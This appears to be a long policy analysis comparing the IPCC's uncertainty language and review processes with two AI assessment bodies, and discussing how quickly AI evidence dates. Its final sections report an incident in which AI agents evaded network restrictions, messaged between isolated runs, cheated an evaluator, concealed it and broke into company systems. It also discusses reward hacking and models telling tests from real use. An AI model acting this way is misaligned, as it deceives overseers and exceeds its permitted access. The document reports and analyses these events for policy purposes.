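Even when experts have traced a number to its source, a minister still needs to know how far to rely on it. Everyday words convey this badly, because one reader takes "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. The IPCC instead uses calibrated language, a fixed set of words for degrees of certainty, each with a stated meaning. Neither AI body appears to have adopted such a scale.

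### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's method comes from a four-page guide by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Before that, its working groups used different methods. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the group on physical science mostly stated likelihoods, while the group on impacts mixed likelihood with confidence.

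Confidence is the authors' trust in a finding. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use these two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, so two teams could start from the same ratings and choose different levels. The authors must therefore explain their reasoning in the chapter, in what the guide calls a "traceable account".

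Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Authors use it only when they know enough to estimate a probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| **Virtually certain** | 99–100% |
| **Very likely** | 90–100% |
| **Likely** | 66–100% |
| **About as likely as not** | 33–66% |
| **Unlikely** | 0–33% |
| **Very unlikely** | 0–10% |
| **Exceptionally unlikely** | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". "About as likely as not" is a probability estimate, and authors are not allowed to use it to mean that they don't know.

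A team's confidence in a probability is separate from the probability itself. A team could have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but very low confidence in any estimate of that chance for a bent coin that nobody has tossed.

### Rating two AI findings

One finding that deserves very high confidence is that general-purpose AI models work less well in languages with little digital text than in English. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites several kinds of evidence, including performance tests, safety tests and studies of medical translation. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Different teams using different methods got consistent results, so the evidence is robust. Agreement is also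 high, partly because the explanation is simple. Models learn from text, and these languages have less of it. The IPCC's guide would even let authors state the finding as fact.

The size of the gap depends on the language, the task and the model, so the Panel should not give a single figure. The Panel also reports that the gap is not narrowing. That claim should have its own confidence rating, probably medium, because it rests on a few recent studies and the next generation of models could overturn it.

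The contested finding is that AI has reduced employment among young workers in exposed occupations. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to rate causes and effects separately, so this finding needs splitting up:

- **Young workers' employment in these occupations has fallen.** Bengio and colleagues report that multiple studies found such a decline since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. That supports medium confidence, perhaps high.
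- **AI caused the fall.** The difference between age groups fits this explanation, but other causes, such as higher interest rates, could also have hit beginners hardest. Confidence should be low.
- **The same is happening in other countries.** The Danish study could have missed a fall in hiring. Authors should report limited evidence and low agreement, with no level of confidence at all.

None of the three claims has a stated likelihood, because nobody has a sound basis for estimating one. A government that read only the combined claim would not know that the doubt is mostly about the cause.

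### Where the method strains

Climate authors can often estimate a likelihood by running many models and checking them against a long record of temperatures. Loss of control over AI has no such record and no agreed model. Jackson and colleagues note that experts on catastrophic AI risk dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main quantities. Under the IPCC's rules, authors assessing such a poorly understood process should not state a confidence level and would write "limited evidence, low agreement". That label would be accurate, but a trivial question that hardly anyone has studied would get the same one.

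The guide helps somewhat by encouraging authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, and to rate if-then statements even when the "if" is very uncertain. Bengio and colleagues already divide loss of control into parts that authors could rate this way. For it to happen, an AI system would need certain capabilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. There is good evidence that models can sometimes tell a test from real use, which is one of the capabilities, but much less evidence on whether future models would have the tendency.

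Readers cannot assume that a series of "likely" steps is likely as a whole. If each of three steps is "likely" given the ones before, the chance of all three could be as low as 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or 29%, which the IPCC would call "unlikely".

Agreement can also mislead when many reports rely on one source, as both AI bodies rely on METR's measurements. Ratings can also become outdated. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Seven months later the UN Panel announced that key risk factors for it had come together. Both statements may have been right when they appeared, so a confidence level about AI should include the date of the models it covers.

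### How readers interpret the words

A scale helps only if readers use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether they do, with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. Participants read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. Some saw only the words. Others could open the IPCC's table defining the terms at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

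A quarter of the participants took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90%, to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33%. The table helped little. Of the 67 people who could consult it, only 6% gave a range for "very likely" that stayed within the IPCC's limits.

Printing numbers in the sentence worked better. The share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell from 53% to 41%, and the median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, which is still too high.

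Some of the confusion may have come from the wording of the sentences. To get enough examples of the negative terms, the researchers had rewritten four of the sentences, which produced phrases such as "very unlikely that hot extremes [...] will not continue" that many people would find hard to follow whatever scale was used.

Later studies found the same pattern in better samples. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) describes a 2012 follow-up with a nationally representative group of Americans. The largest study collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) reports that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding numbers beside the words brought readings closer to the intended meaning and made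 them more alike across languages. That matters for the UN Panel, which publishes its executive summary in six languages.

None of these studies tested the officials the reports are written for. An official who reads assessments every week may do better, but many ministers read the findings in a newspaper or a one-page briefing, without the table.

Budescu also wants the IPCC to redefine its terms to match ordinary usage. When the researchers drew new boundaries from American readers' answers, about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations fell within them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own boundaries. Printing the numbers every time is simpler. Redefining "very likely" would make it hard to compare new reports with old ones, and authors would lose a word for probabilities above 90%.

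The AI bodies have no existing definitions to preserve, but they should not invent a new scale lightly. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) points out that official vocabularies vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few. In US intelligence reports, for example, "likely" means 55% to 80%. A minister may read the same word that day in a climate report, where it has a different meaning.

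### Five experts and three answers

To print one number, authors often have to combine several experts' estimates. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2% and the median (the middle estimate) is 5%.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so the five estimates become roughly 0.001, 0.010, 0.053, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is about 0.036, which converts back to a probability of about 3.5%.

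All three calculations are correct, but they respond differently when an expert moves to a more extreme view:

| Method | Result | If the lowest estimate were 0.001% | If the highest were 90% | What the result hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean** | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% | Four of the five experts gave a lower figure |
| **Median** | 5% | 5% | 5% | How far the others are from the middle |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | How much one very low estimate pulls it down |

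The mean of the experts' estimates is reasonable if one expert is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean is sensitive to the difference between 0.1% and 0.001%, which barely affects the ordinary mean, but a single estimate of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero. Researchers can check which method does best on ordinary forecasting questions, but not for a disaster that has never happened.

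The choice of summary figure can decide a policy. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of harm is above 4%. The mean and the median are above that threshold, but the geometric mean is not. Printing only one of these figures in effect makes the decision for the reader, so an assessment should show all five estimates and name the method behind any summary.

The Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, handled disagreement well in one case by reporting two groups' forecasts separately. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median was 20% for experts in AI forecasting and 8% for superforecasters. A pooled figure of about 14% would have hidden this difference.

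### Does consensus make experts too cautious?

When a group has to agree on every sentence, it may leave out a serious possibility that half its members doubt. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer et al., 2007) makes this criticism of the IPCC. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the IPCC did not think the science could support a figure. The report disclosed the omission, but many readers saw only the range. Its upper end was well below the 88 centimetres in the 2001 report, so the danger seemed to have shrunk.

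Part of the narrowing came from better information, but the omitted process was the one that could do the most damage. The IPCC handled this better in its 2021 report. It gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 for very high emissions, and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. This let the IPCC keep a defensible range and still inform coastal planners about the worst case.

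Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that the problem goes beyond one report. They found that climate scientists had underestimated several effects of warming, and suggested that scientists' habits of restraint and scepticism lead them to prefer less alarming claims. Working in a group can make this worse. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that authors may stay too close to figures in earlier reports.

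Herrando-Pérez (2019) counted how often IPCC reports used each term for uncertainty and judged the language conservative. But the count alone cannot show whether that judgment is right, because medium confidence is appropriate when the evidence is middling.

Some warnings have also been too strong, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge. In 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic, but the air there warmed and none formed that winter. The IPCC's 2007 report called it very likely that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. For the period 1998 to 2012, 111 of 114 climate model runs showed faster warming than thermometers recorded. The same scientists can therefore look cautious or excitable, depending on whether a reviewer searches only for underestimates or only for false alarms.

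Predictions about AI have been wrong in both directions. Forecasters expected AI to take much longer than it did to win gold at the mathematical Olympiad. But in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, later a senior adviser to the Safety Report, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still train them. Some members of an AI panel may be reluctant to alarm people, while others have campaigned for years to do so. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the panel understates risk and to correct its findings upwards.

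A better remedy is to have members write down their own estimates before discussion can influence them, as Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest. Panels can also check how often their claims turn out to be true. Of every hundred claims they call "very likely", at least ninety should be true. AI panels could do this sooner than the IPCC, because many of their forecasts can be checked within a year or two.

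### How the AI bodies express doubt

Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, but they do not give a probability. They are more precise about the kind of evidence behind each risk. They say that harms from AI-generated media have robust empirical support, while the case for some future risks rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

They also present four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four "plausible" and report little expert consensus on which is most likely. Giving no probabilities is honest, but some readers will treat the four as equally likely, which nobody has claimed.

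The Safety Report handles dissent best where it explains why experts disagree. Economists, for example, differ over AI's effect on jobs partly because they differ over whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. It is less clear who is responsible for the text, because the disclaimer assigns responsibility to the chair, Bengio, but adds that the report does not necessarily represent his views.

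In its disclaimer, the UN Panel claims "a broad consensus among its members" and calls their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". The Panel doesn't say which points members disagreed on or how many members disagreed. Members could refuse to approve the report as a whole, but someone who objected to a single paragraph had little reason to do so.

Near the end of its report, the Panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and biological misuse. This list is useful, but the doubts should appear beside the findings they affect. For example, the Panel explains the contrast between American and Danish workers much earlier in the report, without indicating that it considers the whole subject unsettled.

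Even in its list of gaps, the Panel states firmly that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. The laboratory trial with novices does not clearly support this, though other studies may. Rating the evidence and agreement behind the claim would have made the Panel address the conflict.

The Panel does better on economic forecasts. It reports estimates ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and explains that experts disagree mostly about how labour markets will absorb AI, and much less about whether AI will advance. However, one figure needs correcting, because the main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to US productivity, while a footnote gives the same number as total productivity growth, which would include gains unrelated to AI.

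### Better ways to record dissent

Panels should normally report disagreement as a range with the reasons for it, like the one for economic forecasts. A government can then see which assumption to examine and what evidence would narrow the range. But the range does not show whether half the panel or only one member holds a view.

Published votes would show how many experts disagree with a finding. Members of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees vote in public and explain their votes. A named vote could be risky for a UN Panel member whose government or employer disliked it, so the Panel could publish only the totals. Even then, an education specialist's vote on a question about hacking would count as much as a cybersecurity specialist's. The Panel could let members abstain, and it could report the votes of the relevant working group separately.

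Minority statements, like judges' dissenting opinions, are the most informative way to record dissent because the dissenters choose their own words. They are also the riskiest, since one determined member could get as much attention as the other 39, and a government could press an expert to object on its behalf. Requiring each statement to have at least three signatures and a citation for every factual claim would discourage frivolous statements without silencing a serious minority.

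The three methods work well together. An entry on young workers might read, with invented numbers: "AI has reduced the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States (low confidence). Of 40 members, 22 agreed, 9 disagreed and 9 abstained. Those who disagreed gave more weight to interest rates." If the Panel did this for its twenty most important findings, each member would have to vote on all twenty, preferably once before the first group discussion and again after the last.

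## Reviewing the draft and approving the summary

All 40 members of a panel can vote for a finding and still be wrong, so most assessors also send their drafts to people who did not write them. The IPCC has the most elaborate system, which ends with governments approving the summary for policymakers line by line. Review mainly serves to catch mistakes, and approval also commits governments to the text.

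### From outline to approved summary

An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, the authors send their first draft to outside experts, who get at least six weeks to comment and normally eight. The authors then send a revised draft to both experts and governments, who get at least eight weeks. Each government returns a single set of comments.

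The authors must answer the comments in writing. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot be among its authors. They check that the authors have considered the comments properly and that the text reflects genuine controversies, but the lead authors have the final say. The drafts stay confidential until the report is finished, when the IPCC publishes them with the comments and the authors' answers.

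The three main reports of the IPCC's latest assessment drew almost 200,000 comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*. About 78,000 were on the 2021 report on physical science. Governments approved that report's summary at an online session from 26 July to 6 August.

Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through them line by line. They "approve" the summary, which means they have discussed and agreed on every line with the authors in the room. The authors can reject any change that conflicts with the chapters. But approval requires consensus, so a single government can block a sentence even if it is true.

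### How a wrong date survived review

The IPCC's 2007 report stated in its chapter on Asia that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The claim came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF that had not been through scientific peer review. The next sentence in the chapter contradicted the claim by putting the glaciers' remaining area in 2035 at 100,000 square kilometres.

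The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) used the IPCC's own records to trace how this got through. Reviewers made 882 comments on the chapter's first draft and 671 on its second. Six experts reviewed the glacier section in the first draft, and none of them criticised it. On the second draft, several people raised doubts:

- **David Saltz**, an ecologist at Ben-Gurion University, spotted the contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors noted that they had "missed to clarify this one" and left the text as it was.
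- **Hayley Fowler** of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west of the region, which seemed to be growing. She listed papers to consult. The authors replied that they could not get hold of them and would consider them for the final version.
- **Clair Hanson**, who worked in the IPCC's technical support unit, pointed out that the section had only one reference. The authors said they had added more.
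- **The Indian government** objected to the claim in the draft summary, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should go. The authors rewrote that part of the summary and the date disappeared from it, but it stayed in the chapter.

Any one of these reviewers' comments would have been a good reason to check where the 2035 date came from, although no reviewer wrote that the year was wrong. The papers Fowler had in mind were at least more cautious about the glaciers disappearing. The council blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully and the review editors for not making them do so.

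The number of comments probably contributed. Reviewers sent in 90,000 on the whole 2007 assessment, and the authors had to answer both trivial and serious ones on a tight schedule. The council recommended that review editors write a short summary of the most important issues soon after the comments arrive. Authors would respond to those issues in detail, answer other substantive comments briefly, and not have to reply to comments on style. The council also wanted review editors to use their full authority, and authors to flag any source that had not been peer reviewed.

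It conceded that these changes would not make the review fully independent, because the scientists in charge of each report also choose its review editors. As one remedy, it suggested a small separate group to oversee the review, like the one at the US National Research Council.

In May 2011 the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors. Anyone can report one to the secretariat. If the authors and the IPCC's leaders cannot agree, at least three experts who did not work on the chapter examine the claim. If the dispute continues, the IPCC can publish it as a "contested erratum". The procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided at the time, so nobody can use it to reopen a finding because of newer research.

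The UN Panel could copy this procedure. It could start with the conflicting descriptions of AI's contribution to US productivity in its first report.

### The figures that governments removed in 2014

When governments met to approve the summary of the IPCC's 2014 mitigation report, they removed figures showing greenhouse gas emissions for countries grouped by region or income because they could not agree on the groupings. Nobody needed to show that the figures were wrong. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the summary lost three whole figures and ten panels. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

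Governments were then negotiating what became the 2015 Paris Agreement, and how countries are grouped affects which ones appear responsible for emissions. Two charts can both be accurate but draw attention to different countries. A chart of recent growth by income group highlights fast-industrialising countries such as China, while one of total emissions since the nineteenth century highlights Europe and North America. The data on country groups stayed in the full report, which governments had only to accept, but far fewer people read it than the summary.

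The scientists involved disagreed about how much harm this did. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group that wrote the report, argued in an article quoted by Carbon Brief that the authors' involvement had kept the text consistent with the science and that the summary "remains scientifically credible". This defence is limited, because every sentence in a summary can be correct even if governments have removed what readers most need. According to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, Edenhofer also warned that the IPCC risked becoming less relevant unless it found a way to present assessments of climate policy in approved summaries.

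David Victor, another author of the report, doubted that the IPCC could avoid such disputes by keeping to clear-cut science, because he thought its conclusions were impossible to separate from policy. John Broome, the only philosopher still involved when the authors drafted the summary, called the experience one of the most extraordinary of his academic life. In the philosophy magazine tpm (2014), he recommended the longer technical summary as more reliable because the summary for policymakers is open to political influence.

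Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), who had also worked on the report, defended the approval process in *Political implications of data presentation*. They thought that shielding the summary from governments would make it less influential, because government approval gives it more weight than other technical reports. According to National Geographic (2014), they wanted scientists and policymakers to talk more, and to start earlier, while a report is still being prepared.

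Some evidence supports their view. In the same assessment, governments deleted a box on the UN climate convention's main objective from the final synthesis report. They had approved a similar box in the summary on climate impacts after long discussion, which made it a third longer. The subject was equally sensitive both times, so the way the scientists in charge ran the session may explain the different outcomes.

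### What approval buys and what it costs

Mach and colleagues compared eight IPCC summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments before and after governments had worked on them. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. In six of them, governments and authors deleted fewer than 20 words for every 100 they added. The two exceptions, which both had especially tense approval sessions, were the 2014 summary on mitigation (33 words deleted per 100 added) and the 2007 summary on impacts (47).

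The researchers also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. The summary's authors made about two-thirds of them before the session, in response to governments' written comments, and these were mostly about clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Changes made during the session more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy. The study gives little support to the idea that diplomats routinely remove the substance from these summaries. But the researchers had worked on the impacts report themselves, and they relied on their own judgment to classify the purpose of each change. Word counts also cannot show whether a longer sentence makes a weaker claim.

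A finding can emerge stronger from a session in which governments oppose it. *Changing climate change* reports that in 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the total carbon dioxide released over time. Those who drafted the finding had heard rumours of this opposition and had prepared their text with particular care. The finding was among the last that governments approved, and the passage on it nearly doubled in length. After that, the three governments could not easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign scientists. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck calls this effect "ownership" of the content.

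The most obvious drawback of government approval is the time it takes. In March 2023, governments met for a week to approve the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. Much of the draft came word for word from earlier IPCC reports, but delegates still had to agree on which points mattered most, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

Long sessions also favour rich countries. The InterAcademy Council found that they often end in all-night meetings, where large delegations and people with stamina can have the most influence. Delegates often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens, according to *Politics of approval*, a book chapter on the IPCC. A single official from a small country then has to read alone what a large delegation can divide among its members overnight.

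Governments can also use their vetoes to weaken the summary. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, among others, weakened the message of the 2023 summary. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* cites other news reports alleging that countries producing fossil fuels and meat had secured changes that contradicted the evidence. If so, the authors, who also have a veto, failed to use it. Omissions are harder for them to prevent and harder for the public to notice, since the Earth Negotiations Bulletin was the only media outlet allowed to watch the negotiations.

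### Who reviewed the AI reports

Neither AI body gives governments a veto, but they differ in how much outside review they have had:

| | IPCC | Safety Report, 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside experts** | Two rounds of review, open to a wide group | Specialists, companies and civil society groups | None named |
| **Governments** | Comment on drafts and approve the summary | Nominees give technical feedback | No formal role in the text |
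| **Final say** | Lead authors on chapters; governments and authors on the summary | The chair and the writers | The 40 members |
| **Comments and answers** | Public once the report is finished | Apparently not public | Apparently not public |
| **What a reader can check** | How the authors handled each objection | Who reviewed the draft | Who wrote the report |

For the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to specialists in each subject. They then sent a combined draft to the government nominees, a group of senior researchers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. The writers adopted the suggestions they thought appropriate, and Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for the report.

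That is a serious review, and the report names the organisations and about 70 informal reviewers, but readers cannot see what any of them objected to. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both reviewed a report about the risks of their own products, and readers cannot tell whether they corrected errors or asked for gentler wording. At least five of the civil society reviewers, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had someone on the writing team. This may not have affected their comments, but the report lists no review editors who could have checked.

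The UN Panel published its report only 17 weeks after its first meeting. The IPCC's two rounds of review take at least 14 weeks, which would have left the Panel at most three weeks to write and revise everything. The members held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report names no outside reviewers and describes wider consultation with external experts as a later step.

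The haste led to small errors. For example, the reference list includes the same OECD report on education three times, under different numbers. The repetition does not make any finding wrong, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught it, along with the conflicting productivity figures.

Tucker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as they do the IPCC's summaries. The Panel largely answers this in its *FAQ*, which rules out any UN review or approval of its findings. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case for asking the Panel to publish summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert feedback. The InterAcademy Council could explain the glacier error only because the IPCC had kept every comment and answer. If a similar error turned up in either AI report, outsiders could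 show that the claim was wrong but probably couldn't explain how it got through review.

### A text governments own or one they cannot alter

Line-by-line approval would work badly for the AI bodies. The UN Panel has to report every year, and a dispute over a few sentences could delay findings that are already going out of date. Governments would also have strong reasons to remove some of the most useful material, such as comparisons of how well different countries' companies test their models.

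The Panel could get part of the benefit without giving up control of its text. It could invite governments and outside experts to comment in writing on a draft of the executive summary, and publish every comment with the members' answers. Most of the changes to the IPCC's 2014 summary on impacts were made in response to written comments, before delegates met to approve it. The IPCC's authors may have taken those comments more seriously because they knew they would soon need the same governments' consent, so the Panel should not expect quite the same effect. A six-week review would still fit before the next report is due in May 2027.

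Governments could also be asked to accept the finished report without being able to change it, as they do with the IPCC's chapters. But if acceptance required consensus, one country could block acceptance of the whole report. It would be safer to let each government state its own position. A government could still disown the report, but it would have to do so in public, and anyone could compare its reasons with its earlier comments on the draft.

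## Keeping up with a fast-moving technology

The longer a report is under review, the older its evidence gets. This matters little for most climate findings, but a report on AI can be out of date by the time ministers read it. An AI panel therefore has to decide how much checking to give up in order to publish sooner, and the right amount depends on the kind of finding.

### Report cycles and the cost of delay

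The environmental assessments are slow. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the IPCC and IPBES cycles "infamously long", but credits them with leaving time for extensive review of drafts. The ozone panels publish full assessments every four years, and the one that covers technology and economics also reports annually. Both AI bodies aim for a full report each year, with shorter publications in between.

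The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete gives a rough idea of what each cycle would cost. If the length doubles every *d* months, a figure that is *m* months old is too low by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/*d*. For the four-to-seven-month range in the UN Panel's report, that gives:

| Age of the evidence | Typical of | Too low by, if doubling takes 7 months | Too low by, if doubling takes 4 months |
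|---|---|---|---|
| **6 years** | IPCC | 1,250 times | 260,000 times |
| **4 years** | Ozone panels | 116 times | 4,100 times |
| **3 years** | IPBES | 35 times | 512 times |
| **1 year** | Both AI reports | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| **2 months** | A fast thematic brief | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

The top rows are only illustrations, since nobody should expect the trend to continue unchanged for six years. The one-year row understates how outdated the AI reports become, because writers stop adding evidence some time before publication and governments use each report until the next one appears. If the gap before publication is three months, the evidence is 15 months old when the next report appears, and the report's figure is too low by a factor of 4 to 13. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, the factor would be about 18.

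The IPCC also has trouble with timing. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the next one is due in 2028. Many governments, including those of the European Union and small island states, want the IPCC's three main reports finished by then. Others, including India, China and Saudi Arabia, have opposed that timetable, arguing that it would leave too little time for research from developing countries and for governments with few experts to review the drafts.

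IPCC meetings in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou and Lima in 2024 and 2025 all ended without an agreed timetable for those reports. The objection to a short review period has some merit, because it is hardest on ministries with only one climate specialist. But some of the objectors are large producers of fossil fuels, and they might benefit from a stocktake without new science.

Governments cannot easily delay the UN Panel in this way, because the General Assembly required a yearly report in the panel's founding resolution. The ozone treaty gives its panels similar protection.

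### What went out of date in 2026

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Safety Report that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. By November, METR's estimate for the leading models was about a working week. METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, so the two are not directly comparable. Tasks that models complete 80% of the time are usually four to six times shorter, which would reduce a 40-hour week to 7 to 10 hours. Even after that rough correction, the February figure was 13 to 20 times too low nine months later.

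The July report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that if this trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. METR's November result confirmed this less than five months later.

In mathematics, the Panel reported that the best score on FrontierMath had reached 88%, and that several AI systems had performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Both statements are still true, but they soon became a poor guide to what AI could do. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). Olympiad and FrontierMath problems have known answers, so high scores on them gave ministers little evidence of whether AI could solve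 problems that no mathematician had solved.

The Panel's main figure on hacking also became outdated. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce a known software flaw, the best models had reached 83.1%, up from 22.6% a year earlier. The UK AI Security Institute runs a harder test of whether a model can break into a whole simulated company network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the institute reported that both models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it.

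The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result does not show that the models could do the same to a well-defended bank. But a government that planned its defences around the July figure would have prepared for an attacker that could exploit single flaws, and by December the models could do much more.

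Other findings have held up better. Bengio and colleagues described AI abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at a hard task and fail at an easier one. This description still fitted OpenAI's agents in October, which monitored training runs well but did badly on the code for running finished models. The February warning that safety tests were becoming less reliable also still holds.

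The Panel wrote in July that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions. Three weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

Findings about the most AI could do at a given moment went out of date fastest, and counts of users also dated quickly. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in February, and the Panel put users of conversational AI at over a billion in July, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Findings about the direction of change, the unevenness of AI abilities and the lack of reliable safeguards held up well.

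The Panel handled the problem of findings that date quickly well in one passage. It reported that agents beat human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. It called these results "a floor, not a ceiling" because models had improved since the tests. Authors could also give each finding a review date. A claim about the best hacking score might need checking after three months, while one about languages with little digital text could probably wait a year.

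### The first thematic brief

The UN Panel's first thematic brief was a good test of how fast it could work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported an intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that considers loss of control over AI the world's most pressing problem. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, but that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

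The Panel released its brief on 21 September, as government leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. This was 62 days after OpenAI's confirmation and 26 days after the technical reports. An IPCC draft normally spends eight weeks in its first round of outside review alone. If the Panel had waited for its next annual report, governments would have received the assessment about ten months after the incident.

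According to the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests between May and July. They passed messages between runs that should have been isolated. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to cover this up, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

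The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons from the incident. The "default interpretation", according to its press release, is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that training can leave agents with aims their developers never chose. This can happen through reward hacking, in which an agent learns to get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The Panel also found that more capable agents may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do, so stopping this incident does not show that people will keep control of stronger systems.

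The Panel was right not to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. One incident can show that something is possible, but estimating how often it happens would also require knowing how many similar runs went without trouble, and the companies hold those records.

The brief reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage serious risks, but makes no recommendations to governments. It also points out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This is a useful argument for sharing incident reports, and it holds whatever one thinks about the risk of catastrophe.

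The speed had drawbacks. Oweke's article says that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the Panel published this one as an "advance unedited version". The brief relied heavily on what the two companies had chosen to disclose, although METR had also investigated. The press release also shows signs of haste, since it repeats a long sentence within the same quotation.

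### The critics' case against the brief

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the brief's choice of case, its humanlike language, its treatment of company liability and the opacity of the Panel itself.

They ask why the Panel chose this incident over others, and why it treated the incident as a problem with AI agents. In their view, it was a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. They write that the system "did exactly what it was built to do", because its developers had given it a fixed goal, taken away the legitimate options and enforced few rules.
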